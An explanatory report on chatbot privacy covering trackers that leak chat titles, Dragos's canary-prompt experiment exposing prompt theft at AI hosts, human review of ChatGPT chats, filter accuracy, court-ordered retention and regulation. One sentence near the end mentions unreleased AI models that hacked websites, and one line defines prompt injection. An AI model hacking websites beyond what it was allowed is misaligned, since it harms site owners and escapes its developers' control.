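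The specialist tools leaked about as often as the general-purpose ones. Eight sent titles and five sent full prompts, again counting iAsk twice. The researchers write that legal tools passed on prompts about a user's immigration status, but the two legal tools in their list of leaks are recorded as sending only titles. Averages for each subject are not very informative because one site often accounts for most of a subject's leaks. SciSpace, for instance, sent roughly 80% of the leaking requests from education tools.

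### How a question gets into a page title

Most of the leaks came from the page title, which the browser displays on the tab. Chatbot sites usually write a short title for each chat so that users can find it again, such as "Dentists in Springfield" for a question about dentists. The site shows this title in its list of chats and also uses it as the page title.

Analytics and advertising scripts routinely read the page title and send it to their owners whenever someone views a page. On a shop's site the title might be "Men's Running Shoes", which reveals little private information. On a chatbot site the title contains a summary of the user's question, so the same script collects that summary even if nobody designed it to collect conversations.

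To find out when this happens, Bekos and colleagues ran further tests on nine of the general-purpose sites, using a modified browser that logs what each script reads. On six sites, a title or prompt went to a tracker as soon as the tester submitted the prompt. On all nine, a title went to a tracker when the tester opened an earlier chat, because the scripts treat this as a new page view. Writesonic, a writing assistant, also sent the title to Google when the tester deleted the chat, so deleting a chat for privacy would have disclosed its subject again.

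Full prompts also leaked in other ways. You.com put the prompt in the page's web address, which advertising scripts also collect, and sent Google an average of 92 requests containing the prompt each time the tester submitted one. On Writesonic and ZenoChat, the prompt went to Microsoft's Clarity, a tool that records visits so that a site's owner can replay them. Clarity read the text from the input box before the site had written a page title. Giving every chat the same title would therefore stop the most common leak but not these two.

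Bekos and colleagues describe the collection as inadvertent. The browser logs support this, since the scripts used the same functions as on any other site. However, logs can't show what the companies knew. In their privacy policies, the sites typically mentioned page views and clicks but didn't explain that these could reveal what a chat was about. Several sites denied sharing data for targeted advertising, although outside advertising and analytics scripts were collecting chat content there.

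### Linking a chat to a person

A leaked title is more harmful if the recipient knows who wrote the chat. Trackers usually recognise a returning browser by a cookie, a small identifying file, and can build a profile without knowing the person's name. An email address can connect that profile to a real person. Of the 13 general-purpose sites that leaked titles or prompts, 11 also sent the user's email address to a tracker.

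On three of the 11 sites, the address and the chat went to different companies, so a tracker there could not necessarily identify the user. The table sorts the leaking sites by how easily one company could have matched the address to the chat. It counts iAsk twice, as the researchers do.

| How the email address and the chat reached trackers | General-purpose sites | Specialist tools |
|---|---|---|
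| Same company, same request | 2 | 1 |
| Same company, separate requests with a shared identifier | 4 | 1 |
| Same company, no shared identifier found | 2 | 5 |
| Different companies | 3 | 1 |
| Email address not sent | 2 | 0 |

The evidence is strongest for the eight sites in the first two rows. One of them, AI Lawyer, sent Meta and ByteDance the user's email address and the title of the legal question in the same request. For the seven entries in the third row, the company might still have matched the two by the user's internet address or browser settings, but the test did not establish this.

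Some sites sent the email address as a hash, a code computed from it. Hashing offers little protection against a company such as Google or Meta, which can hash its own account holders' addresses and look for a match. iAsk's companion, the only health tool on the list, sent the address in plain text.

Switching between chatbots may not help users much either. Google received more than 40% of the tracker traffic from the general-purpose sites, and Google, Microsoft, ByteDance and Meta together received more than 70%. The test recorded only what left the browser, so it does not show whether these companies used the chat titles for advertising, stored them unread or threw them away.

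### Other audits and lawsuits over trackers

Jazlan and colleagues carried out a smaller audit at about the same time. They recorded the traffic from 20 general-purpose chatbots after sending each a single prompt, and also found that some shared chat content with outside companies. Bekos and colleagues argue that one prompt is too few, because some leaks occur only later in a visit. In their own further tests of nine sites, three (Manus, QuillBot and ChatOn) leaked nothing when the tester submitted a prompt but leaked the title of an earlier chat when the tester opened it.

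Girish and colleagues found that the four chatbots they examined sent chats' web addresses and user identifiers to advertising and analytics firms. These firms normally cannot use the address to read a chat without logging in to the user's account, but they could open the page if the user has made it public.

Users have filed class actions against OpenAI and Perplexity, alleging that trackers on the companies' sites passed on the content of their conversations. The Stony Brook audit supports part of the claim against OpenAI. In May 2026, ChatGPT's site sent chat titles to Meta and email addresses to Google, though the researchers did not find it sending full prompts. They also tested Perplexity and did not list it among the sites that leaked, but the complaint against it may concern an earlier version of the site or something the test did not cover. The audit also cannot show whether any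 particular plaintiff's chats reached a tracker.

OpenAI and xAI removed the trackers that were collecting chat content from ChatGPT and Grok during the study. The researchers notified the other sites, and TheLawGPT fixed its leak by changing the tracker's settings. Six other sites acknowledged the report or passed it to the responsible staff.

The results may not apply to every visitor. The researchers accepted all cookies, left the sites' settings unchanged and connected from one location in the eastern United States. A site may load fewer trackers for someone who refuses consent or lives in a country with stricter rules. The researchers also ran each test only once per type of account, so they could not confirm that accounts registered with a Gmail address leak more, as they appeared to.

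A site that passed the test may still leak prompts. The researchers searched for the exact text and its usual web encoding, so they would have missed a prompt that a script had scrambled. A test in the browser also can't detect data that a site's server sends directly to an advertiser, and the audit did not cover mobile apps.

### Two million prompts with planted secrets

To follow prompts beyond the first server, the industrial security firm Dragos planted secrets in them and waited for someone to use one. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, published on November 19, 2026, Dragos's chief research officer, HD Moore (2026), reported that three companies that run models had been breached, prompts had been stolen, and zero data retention settings had been ignored. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* describes the method in detail. Between July and November,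 Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. The prompts contained canaries, unique fake secrets such as private web links and login keys for Amazon's cloud. The keys worked, but they opened empty accounts that logged every attempt to use the keys.

Dragos put each secret in only one request, so it could trace any use of that secret back to a particular prompt, model, router and privacy setting. If it had sent the same key to ten hosts and someone later logged in with it, Dragos would have known that one of the ten had leaked the key, but not which.

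This identifies the request, but not necessarily the company at fault. If a request went through a router and two hosts, any of the three could have leaked it. Dragos therefore also mapped the routes. Its requests contained the address of an image on its own server, and any system that fetched the image revealed that system's IP address. It also sent slightly faulty requests. Each router that passed one on wrapped the next company's error message in its own, and the nested messages revealed the chain. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system it could not identify. A deployer using such a route can't check the retention policy of every company that handles its users' text.

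Use of a planted key is strong evidence of theft, since ordinary software doesn't normally log in with keys it finds in prompts. An opened link is weaker evidence because security scanners and search tools may open links automatically. One large US provider, for instance, was still visiting a planted link more than two months after a single request to its search service. The experiment can show that a company leaked prompts, but it can't rule out a leak, because it would miss anyone who copied prompts without using the secrets in them.

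### Thefts at three hosts

Attackers used secrets that Dragos had sent to three hosts. The earliest theft began in mid-July. The largest involved one host, to which Dragos sent a couple of hundred keys during a few short periods in late October. The attacker obtained every request from those periods, tested some keys within hours, searched the accounts for more secrets and tried to add new users to keep access.

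One attacker appears to have broken into two of the hosts at once, because keys sent to both turned up together on one rented server. None of the three hosts knew about the thefts until Dragos told them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026).

Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that Dragos believes the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too. This inference is reasonable because the hosts processed the test prompts alongside ordinary traffic, and an attacker who took every test prompt in October was probably copying everything. Nobody has published an estimate of how many customers this affected.

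The October keys all came from one host and a few short periods. A leak from Dragos itself is possible, but it would probably have exposed keys from many hosts and dates.

### Why zero data retention did not help

Moore wrote that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside the host's systems. Zero data retention applies only after the host has answered a request, and to answer it, the host must receive the prompt in a form the model can read. An intruder can copy the prompt as it arrives, and the host can't delete that copy.

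Dragos thinks the October attacker was copying requests in this way. Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the host had rejected before any model ran, which suggests the attacker was intercepting traffic where it entered the host's systems. KBY Technologies notes that this is Dragos's interpretation and that nobody has confirmed the cause.

The stolen requests marked for zero data retention came from the other two hosts, and it is less clear how the attackers obtained them. The attackers may have copied the requests on arrival, or the hosts may have stored them despite the setting. Stopping the attackers would prevent the copying, but it would not stop the hosts from storing requests they were told not to keep.

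NEAR AI runs models for other firms, and its *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes a separate breach that shows the same weakness. An intruder exploited a flaw in the software that runs the models. The company found no sign that the intruder had read stored conversations from its chat product, but on November 8 the intruder could have watched requests as the server processed them, including requests in the company's "confidential mode".

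By contrast, a host called Together AI leaked samples of customers' prompts that it had stored for software testing. Faisal (2026) reports in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that the company's AI coding agent published a password to the collection by mistake, and an outsider downloaded the samples. The samples included five fake credentials that security researchers had planted. The leak came from an ordinary mistake, as did the exposure of chatbot conversations through open databases. Together AI could have prevented it by not keeping the samples.

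### Resellers who logged prompts

Some of the people who used Dragos's secrets got them without breaking into anything, by selling access to models on an online marketplace that sends requests to whoever offers the lowest price. They undercut the other sellers, turned on request logging and kept the prompts that customers sent them.

The sellers appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One, using a Mac in France, tried to log in to Dragos's test servers by manually typing passwords from two prompts. Software that collects links automatically would not do that, so this is some of the clearest evidence in the experiment that a person read a prompt.

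One of the planted keys this person tested reached the marketplace through a router that forwarded some of its traffic there without telling customers. The router's operator has since told Dragos that it has stopped doing this. Another seller added about 1,000 hidden tokens, or pieces of text, to every prompt. Dragos has not named the marketplace, so deployers can't check whether their requests went through it.

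If a deployer always picks the cheapest host, people who want to read prompts can easily attract its business by charging less than other hosts, though a low price alone doesn't prove that a host is dishonest.

### The Chinese lab that opened private links

A Chinese AI lab opened the planted links from more than half of the prompts Dragos sent to its models between July and October. The share was about two-thirds for requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention, so the settings apparently gave no protection. The lab did not necessarily single out the marked requests, since they may have gone to different models or taken different routes.

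Dragos sent prompts to US companies that resell the lab's models, and these triggered the same link-opening system. Text from a deployer's prompts might therefore have reached the Chinese lab even if the deployer had chosen a US host to prevent this.

Moore's original post did not name the lab. A week later, Reuters reported that Dragos had identified it as MiniMax, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données, Apple retire Talkie* (2026) also cites the Reuters report.

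*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) summarises an explanation that MiniMax had already published on November 24. The company said its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, saved them in logs and automatically opened some of them. It acknowledged that some of these requests were marked for zero data retention. MiniMax said it had switched the system off on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the saved links. Apart from the opened links, it found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or replies had reached outsiders.

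This explanation could account for most of the opened links. The timing fits less well, because the links were typically opened two to three days after Dragos sent them. A scanner meant to catch dangerous links would be more useful if it worked immediately, but a company might scan its logs in batches.

MiniMax did not comment on two other findings. After visits to the links stopped on October 22, someone tried to download private software code mentioned in the prompts. And 24 days after Dragos sent one prompt, someone posted the link from that prompt in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes.

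Dragos had given the company only the first eight characters of that link, so whoever posted it had access to a stored copy. Dragos concluded that this was a copy of the full prompt, but it could have been just the log of links that MiniMax admits keeping. The people who opened the link may have been staff looking into Dragos's complaint. The evidence for stored links is therefore much stronger than the evidence for stored prompts.

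Storing only the links would still break the promise of zero data retention, because a link in a prompt is part of the prompt. It can also be the most sensitive part, because some private documents, like shared chats, open for anyone with the link.

### OpenRouter's response

On November 22, OpenRouter announced that it had removed three hosts and withdrawn the zero data retention label from 125 endpoints. An endpoint is one host's version of one model, so a single company can have many. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) explains that some of the 125 lost the label only as a precaution, so the total does not show how many broke their retention promises. OpenRouter also notified potentially affected customers and said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

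*OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026) reports that OpenRouter separately emailed users to warn that outsiders might have read prompts and replies sent through MiniMax's models. Atlas Cloud, a US company that resells those models, stopped sending traffic to MiniMax and told users of three models to treat any password or key they had submitted as exposed. Changing passwords would not protect any private details in the prompts, such as those about an illness or a marriage.

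As of December 1, OpenRouter had not named the three hosts it removed. Dragos has not named the three that attackers broke into, and neither company says whether they are the same three. OpenRouter's announcement links to notices from Novita, Phala and Together but does not identify any of these hosts as removed. Customers who received no notice have to trust that OpenRouter correctly worked out who was affected.

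The missing names also make Dragos's findings hard for outsiders to check, and Dragos, as a security vendor, has an interest in alarming findings. But Together AI's account of the stolen fake credentials and MiniMax's admission that it opened links don't rely on Dragos's claims, and OpenRouter removed hosts only after its own investigation. The experiment can't show how common such leaks are because the published accounts omit the number of hosts tested and the number of prompts sent to each.

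OpenRouter plans to run similar tests continuously, check whether hosts forward requests to other companies, and restore the zero data retention label only after "appropriate assurances and validation". Its labels have until now been based on hosts' own accounts of their practices. Testing should make the labels more reliable, but it would still miss a host that kept prompts without using the secrets in them.

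## Documents on human review, retention and reuse of conversations

Strangers can also read users' conversations without any breach or broken promise. Leaked instructions, privacy terms, court orders and regulators' decisions show that companies have given chats to contractors to rate, kept chats that users had deleted, and built a new product from private messages.

### Project Lily

OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the chatbot's replies, as Cox reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026) for the news site 404 Media. Cox saw instruction guides, the contractors' Slack channels, the rating system and several real prompts.

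A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads a user's prompt, which can include the whole conversation. They summarise what the user wanted, then rate and criticise a set of ChatGPT replies. The documents show contractors training the chatbot to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human.

The dashboard hides usernames, but above some prompts it shows a "user memories summary", an overview of what the person has used ChatGPT for before, which sometimes includes where they live. A town, a job and an illness may together be enough for a neighbour to recognise someone. The guide tells contractors to escalate tasks that contain personal information, but they can do so only after seeing it.

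Cox did not quote any of the prompts, to protect sources. A handful of prompts is also too few to show how often contractors see identifying details. OpenAI did not dispute that people read the chats. It told 404 Media that a version of its Privacy Filter model removes personal information first, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through.

Project Lily is separate from the safety review of flagged chats, which can lead to a police report. Project Lily's contractors read ordinary requests, so following the rules does not prevent them from reading a user's chats.

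### What the companies tell users

Users can opt out by turning off ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting, which is on by default. OpenAI says temporary chats are exempt, as are business accounts unless the organisation chooses to share its data.

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* tells users that the company trains on their conversations and tries to reduce the personal information in them. It doesn't mention that people may read them, which is disclosed on a separate help page. According to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, OpenAI did not answer when 404 Media asked where it told users about human readers, then pointed to a help page after the article appeared. A plainer notice is possible, since Google's Gemini states that humans review some saved chats.

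When a user opts out, OpenAI promises only that it will not train on new conversations. It normally erases a deleted chat within 30 days, unless it has already removed the identifying details and separated the chat from the account. Someone who deletes an old chat after hearing about Project Lily may therefore be too late to have it erased.

Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models. According to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, the company separates chats from the user's ID before any review and lets a small number of staff involved in training access them.

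Reports differ on whether Claude users have to opt in or opt out. Constantin says the review covers people who switch the setting on, while *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic enabled the setting by default in 2025. *Anthropic Privacy Update* describes a screen that asked users to decide by September 28 of that year, with retention of up to five years for those who agreed. The screen's switch was already on, so users who clicked "Accept" without changing it had agreed.

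Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that users who later turn off the model improvement setting cannot withdraw their chats from models already trained. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may use flagged chats to train its safety models whatever the user has chosen. A chat flagged by mistake can therefore be used for this training even if the user has refused.

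European law may require OpenAI to tell users more clearly who receives their data. The EU's highest court ruled in September 2025 that an organisation must tell people, when it collects their data, who will receive it, even if the recipient cannot identify anyone. Constantin concludes that hiding usernames from contractors does not release OpenAI from this duty. But the case concerned a banking authority that had passed comments to a consulting firm, and a court would still have to decide whether OpenAI's existing pages give enough notice.

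Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two American users filed a proposed class action in September 2026. They allege that OpenAI misled users about their privacy while "strangers" at outside companies reviewed millions of chats. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs* describes another, filed in October, which alleges that OpenAI trained on children's chats without valid consent. Neither complaint has yet led to a finding against the company.

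### Whether users expect human readers

Some of the prompts Cox saw asked ChatGPT to keep the content to itself, which suggests that the writers did not expect a person to read them. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing their conversations. This person has seen far more prompts than any outside researcher, but is still guessing at what users think.

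A DuckDuckGo survey gives broader but less direct evidence. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026) reports that 53% of respondents did not know whether AI tools train on their chats, and 75% did not know whether law enforcement can subpoena them. One in three AI users had told a chatbot secrets they had kept from people they trusted.

DuckDuckGo sells privacy products, so it benefits from such results. Its figures are also larger because they combine "did not know" with "unsure". The report gives no result for a question about human readers. The share of people who don't expect human readers is probably higher than 53%, because someone can know that a company trains on chats and still assume that only machines process them.

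### How the Privacy Filter works and what it misses

OpenAI relies on its Privacy Filter to hide identifying details from contractors. OpenAI (2026) released the filter to the public in April with a model card that describes how the filter works and how often it fails.

The filter reads the text once and labels each token (a word or part of a word) as ordinary text or as one of eight kinds of personal information. These are names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates such as birthdays, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. A second step chooses the most plausible sequence of labels, so that all the digits of a phone number get the same label. Other software can then replace the number with a placeholder.

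The filter's eight categories do not include illnesses, employers or love affairs. OpenAI designed the filter to preserve context that does not strongly point to a particular person, since a reviewer could hardly judge a reply about a miscarriage if every mention of it had been removed. Even a filter that made no mistakes would therefore leave much of the private information in a chat, and might leave enough for someone who knows the writer to recognise them.

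The table shows the filter's results in OpenAI's tests. Recall is the detection rate, here the share of personal information that the filter found.

| Test | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Large artificial benchmark in several languages | 98.0% | 94.0% |
| Passwords and keys in software code | 96.5% | 74.7% |
| Artificial medical and legal questions | 79.5% | 41.4% |
| Short English examples with a clue before the detail | 86.3% | 95.1% |
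| Short English examples with a clue after the detail | 70.5% | 86.9% |
| The detail alone, with no clue | 58.4% | 81.6% |

The filter found 91.9% of phone numbers that followed a clue, such as the phrase "my home landline number", but only 31.8% of those without one. It found only 41.4% of addresses even when a clue came immediately before them. Recall also fell when the clue was much earlier in the text, which is a particular weakness for long conversations.

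A filter with a 98% chance of catching each personal detail would miss at least one in about 18% of chats containing ten such details. With a 79.5% chance, it would miss at least one in about 90% of those chats. The real figures would differ, because OpenAI measured recall by token and errors in the same chat are probably related.

The test on medical and legal questions is the closest to the chats that people would least like others to read. OpenAI attributes some of the errors to the test itself, which contains unusual account numbers and counts only the question writer's details as personal. Fine-tuning on a tenth of the training examples for that test raised recall to 96.0% and precision to 96.3%. A company can do much better with labelled examples of the right kind, but it may have to let people read private text to get realistic ones.

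These figures are only a rough guide to what contractors see. OpenAI uses a version of the filter that may differ from the public one, and most of the test text was artificial. The model card also gives two different recall figures, 86.3% and 95.6%, for what seem to be the same 1,181 English examples. OpenAI warns users not to treat the filter as a guarantee of anonymity.

### Chats that a court ordered OpenAI to keep

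The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT's output logs, including those it would normally have erased after a user deleted the chat. The newspaper and other publishers feared that people who had used ChatGPT to get around paywalls would delete the evidence. The order covered consumer accounts and most deployers of OpenAI's models, but not Enterprise customers or those with zero data retention.

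For about four and a half months, until September 26, 2025, a court order in the New York Times' lawsuit required OpenAI to keep new chat logs. Chats already saved under the order remained available for the lawsuit after that date. While the order applied to new logs, chats that users deleted disappeared from view but stayed in OpenAI's storage. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI says it fought the retention demand and restored users' control over their chats.

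The dispute then moved to how many chats the plaintiffs could examine. According to OpenAI, the Times first demanded 1.4 billion. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported that the court eventually considered a random sample of 20 million chats from December 2022 to November 2024, excluding those of business and API customers. Therefore, none of the sampled chats began while the preservation order was in force.

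OpenAI wanted to search the sample for conversations involving the plaintiffs' work and hand over only those. This would have exposed far fewer people, but the plaintiffs would have had to trust OpenAI's search. Judge Wang rejected the proposal and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats*, the judge considered the logs relevant both to the alleged infringement and to OpenAI's claim that the Times had manipulated evidence.

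In December Judge Wang refused to reconsider. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), the judge thought OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk, since the company would remove identifying details and a protective order would restrict access. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision on January 5, 2026, finding it "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

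OpenAI complied. It says its controls prevent the Times from copying or printing chats not directly relevant to the case. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a further 88 million output logs that predate its filter against reproducing protected books and articles.

Even rare mistakes in removing identifying details add up across so many chats. If one chat in a thousand still identified its writer, the first sample would contain 20,000 of them. OpenAI's argument that chats remain private even after identifying details are removed applies equally to the prompts it gives contractors. The judges' view that masking and restricted access were enough could help OpenAI defend Project Lily, although no court supervises the contractors' work.

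Individual chats also reach courts by other routes. The Washington Post found a dozen recent cases in which chatbot logs appeared in public court records, and many of the logs came from users' own devices, according to Tech Times UK. A company's promise to delete its copy would not have kept those logs private.

### Private messages in the Lee Luda chatbot

In December 2020 the South Korean company Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. The company already ran apps, including Science of Love, that analysed people's relationships. Customers uploaded their private conversations from KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging service, and received an assessment of how their partner felt about them.

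Scatter Lab used about 9.4 billion of these messages, from about 600,000 customers, to develop Lee Luda. It also built a collection of about 100 million messages written by women in their twenties, from which the chatbot picked its replies. A user could therefore receive a sentence that a woman had written to her partner. Some replies appeared to contain real names and addresses. Scatter Lab withdrew the chatbot in January 2021 after complaints about privacy and hateful remarks.

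Scatter Lab argued that its customers had consented, because its privacy policy listed developing new services as one use of their data. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission rejected this argument in April 2021. It found that people who had uploaded messages to learn about a relationship could not have expected the company to use those messages in a chatbot, and that logging in was not clear consent. The commission fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, about $93,000. It also found that the company had collected data from children under 14 without their parents' consent and had posted some messages on GitHub.

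Even clear consent from the customers would not have covered their partners, whose messages were in every uploaded conversation and who may never have heard of the app. Chatbot users often paste in other people's messages too. In June 2025 a Seoul court ordered Scatter Lab to pay 100,000 to 400,000 won each to some of the users who had sued it.

The case does not show that all training on chats is unlawful. OpenAI tells users much more directly than Scatter Lab did that it trains on their conversations, and current chatbots compose replies instead of picking them from stored messages. But the commission's test, whether people could reasonably have expected the use, also suits human review, because a ChatGPT user may expect OpenAI to train on a conversation without expecting a contractor to read it.

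### Italy's decisions on ChatGPT and Replika

Italy's data protection authority temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing Italian users' data in March 2023, shortly after ChatGPT's cache fault. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about a month. In December 2024 the authority announced a €15 million fine and ordered six months of public information advertising. According to Constantin, €9 million of the fine was for processing data without an adequate legal basis. The authority also criticised OpenAI's age checks and the company's failure to report the cache fault to the authority.

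OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed. A court in Rome reportedly annulled it in March 2026, so the fine is now weak support for any claim that OpenAI's training was unlawful.

Replika is a companion app made by the American company Luka. Italy's data protection authority blocked it in February 2023, partly because the app had no effective way to keep children out, and fined Luka €5 million in 2025. It found that Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for processing users' data and that its privacy notice was inadequate. The authority opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the model behind the app, so the fine did not settle whether the company could use intimate chats for training.

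European law allows a company to use personal data without consent on the basis of "legitimate interests" if it needs the data for a lawful purpose and people's rights do not outweigh that purpose. A use that people would not expect is harder to justify on this basis.

### Reasons for human review and ways to reduce it

People who read real chats can find faults that automatic measures miss. If users give flattering replies good ratings, a model's makers may not notice the flattery, but a trained reviewer can mark such replies down. The lawsuits over suicides show that flattery may be dangerous. Real messages also improve safety filters, as OpenAI found when it trained its moderation model on its own traffic. Project Lily's contractors escalate tasks with "potential safety concerns", so they may find dangerous chats that no filter flagged.

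The main objection to human review is that all users benefit, while the people who lose privacy mostly don't know about it. Each additional reader could also copy a chat, as the Taskup worker did with AI Dungeon stories. Some users may stop confiding in the chatbot, as they might if chats were reported to the police, though nobody has measured how many would. Reviewers would then see fewer of the conversations in which a better reply matters most.

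Companies can learn some of the same things without reading chats. In 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system for aggregated analysis. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details, and a program groups similar summaries. The model then describes each group, and the system discards groups that represent too few users. Analysts see the descriptions of the remaining groups instead of the chats. Anthropic has used Clio to find patterns of misuse and to look for errors in its safety filters. In 2025 OpenAI's researchers similarly used automatic classifiers to sort about a million ChatGPT conversations by topic without reading them.

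Aggregated analysis works well for questions about large groups, such as how many people ask about medication. It is poor at finding one person in danger, because its privacy rule also removes rare cases. It can't replace Project Lily's ratings either, since someone has to read a reply to judge its tone. The company must still store and process the chats, so the analysis doesn't protect them from a thief or a court order.

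When people have to read chats, the number they need depends on the purpose. To estimate the share of bad replies to within one percentage point, a company needs a random sample of about 9,600 chats, whether it holds a million or a billion. Training a model on human ratings takes many more, but the company could get some of those chats from paid volunteers, as WildChat got conversations by offering free access. But volunteers may avoid intimate subjects, so a model trained only on their chats could handle those subjects worse.

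Companies can also ask users for permission before people review their conversations. Apple suspended human review of recordings from its voice assistant, Siri, in August 2019 after The Guardian reported that contractors heard private conversations. Apple resumed the work that autumn using only its own employees and recordings from people who had opted in. OpenAI could do the same with ChatGPT, but its sample would be smaller and less typical. It could also remove the memory summary from tasks that contractors can judge without it.

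## Recommended practices for deployers and the evidence for them

Standards bodies, security groups, lawmakers and regulators all give advice on running a text-generation service, but most of it is general. They tell deployers to have a content filter or an incident plan, but usually not how accurate the filter must be or which conversations staff may read. Known failures are a better guide to which measures matter, although researchers have tested only a few directly.

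### Who recommends or requires what

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) is voluntary guidance that applies the US standards agency's general advice on AI risk to generative systems. Its roughly 200 suggested actions include defining which requests an application should refuse, checking that fine-tuning has not weakened safeguards, giving users a means of redress, and listing every outside company with access to the organisation's content. Latitude had no such list in 2021, when OpenAI sent AI Dungeon stories to a labelling vendor without Latitude's knowledge. But the actions set no maximum error rate or retention period, so a company could follow them and still read every flagged conversation.

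In August, OWASP (2026), a non-profit security community, updated its list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. Prompt injection, in which text makes a model behave in ways its developer did not intend, comes first and disclosure of sensitive information second, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* reports that practitioners' votes counted for about 75% of the ranking and data on 7,714 incidents for the rest. The order therefore mainly reflects expert opinion. Prompt injection, for example, won the vote despite a limited number of recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

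California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) regulates companion chatbots. According to Built In, it covers chatbots that give human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs, but not those for customer service or office work. Operators must have procedures to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and must direct users to crisis helplines. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains that they must also publish these procedures. From July 2027 they must report to the state every year. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

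In the UK, the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users share content with each other, searches the internet or publishes pornography, according to RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026). A private story generator might fall outside the act until it adds a public library of users' stories. *Starmer to extend online safety rules to AI chatbots after Grok scandal* (Booth, 2026) reported that the government promised in February 2026 to close this gap. Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* describes a new power that could bring many more chatbots under the rules, with penalties of up to 10% of global revenue.

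Australia's rules have covered companion chatbots since March 2026. According to eSafety (2026), the country's online safety regulator, these services must offer crisis information and must either prevent sexually explicit content or check users' ages. A company that ignores a direction to comply risks a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. eSafety also found that many companion services did not check their output for child sexual exploitation material. Two of them, Nomi and Chub AI, reported having no dedicated safety staff or moderators.

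The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires a legal basis for each use of personal data. Companies may keep the data only as long as that use requires, but the law sets no fixed period. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, advised in an opinion on AI models that disclosing a use of personal data does not necessarily mean people expect that use. South Korea's regulator had reasoned similarly about the chatbot Lee Luda.

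The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. On October 14, 2026, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long (Curi, 2026, in *Scoop*). An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands to CBS News, which reported that the investigation began that summer (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The FTC wants records of security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and privacy policies, which would let it compare the companies' promises with their conduct. The demands are not findings of wrongdoing. Because they followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites, the FTC may pay little attention to private conversations.

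The FTC ordered seven chatbot companies to explain how they test and monitor their products and limit children's use, according to *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (Bloomberg Government, 2025). In June 2026, Condon reported in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* that a group of states was also investigating OpenAI.

### Practices graded by evidence

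In the table, "tested" means researchers measured the problem and the results directly support the practice. "Inferred" means known cases suggest the practice would have helped. "Advice" means experts or regulators recommend the practice, but there is no good evidence of how much it helps.

| Practice | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the policy | Rules that permit harm or confuse annotators | Inferred | Staff time |
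| Screen fine-tuning data | Prohibited text that users did not request | Inferred | Loss of some harmless text |
| Measure both error types on the service's own traffic | A threshold that suits another service | Tested | Someone reads users' messages |
| Test access control | Strangers opening stored conversations | Inferred, strongly | A few days of engineering |
| Run a new filter silently | A surge of false positives at launch | Inferred | Delay |
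| Block or regenerate before banning | Wrongful bans | Inferred | Persistent abusers stay longer |
| Offer appeals | Errors that nobody corrects | Advice | Staff time, and more reading |
| Keep less text for less time | Large breaches | Inferred, strongly | Weaker investigations |
| Limit and log staff access | Snooping and leaks by insiders | Inferred | Slower support |
| Keep trackers off chat pages | Chat content reaching advertisers | Tested | Less marketing data |
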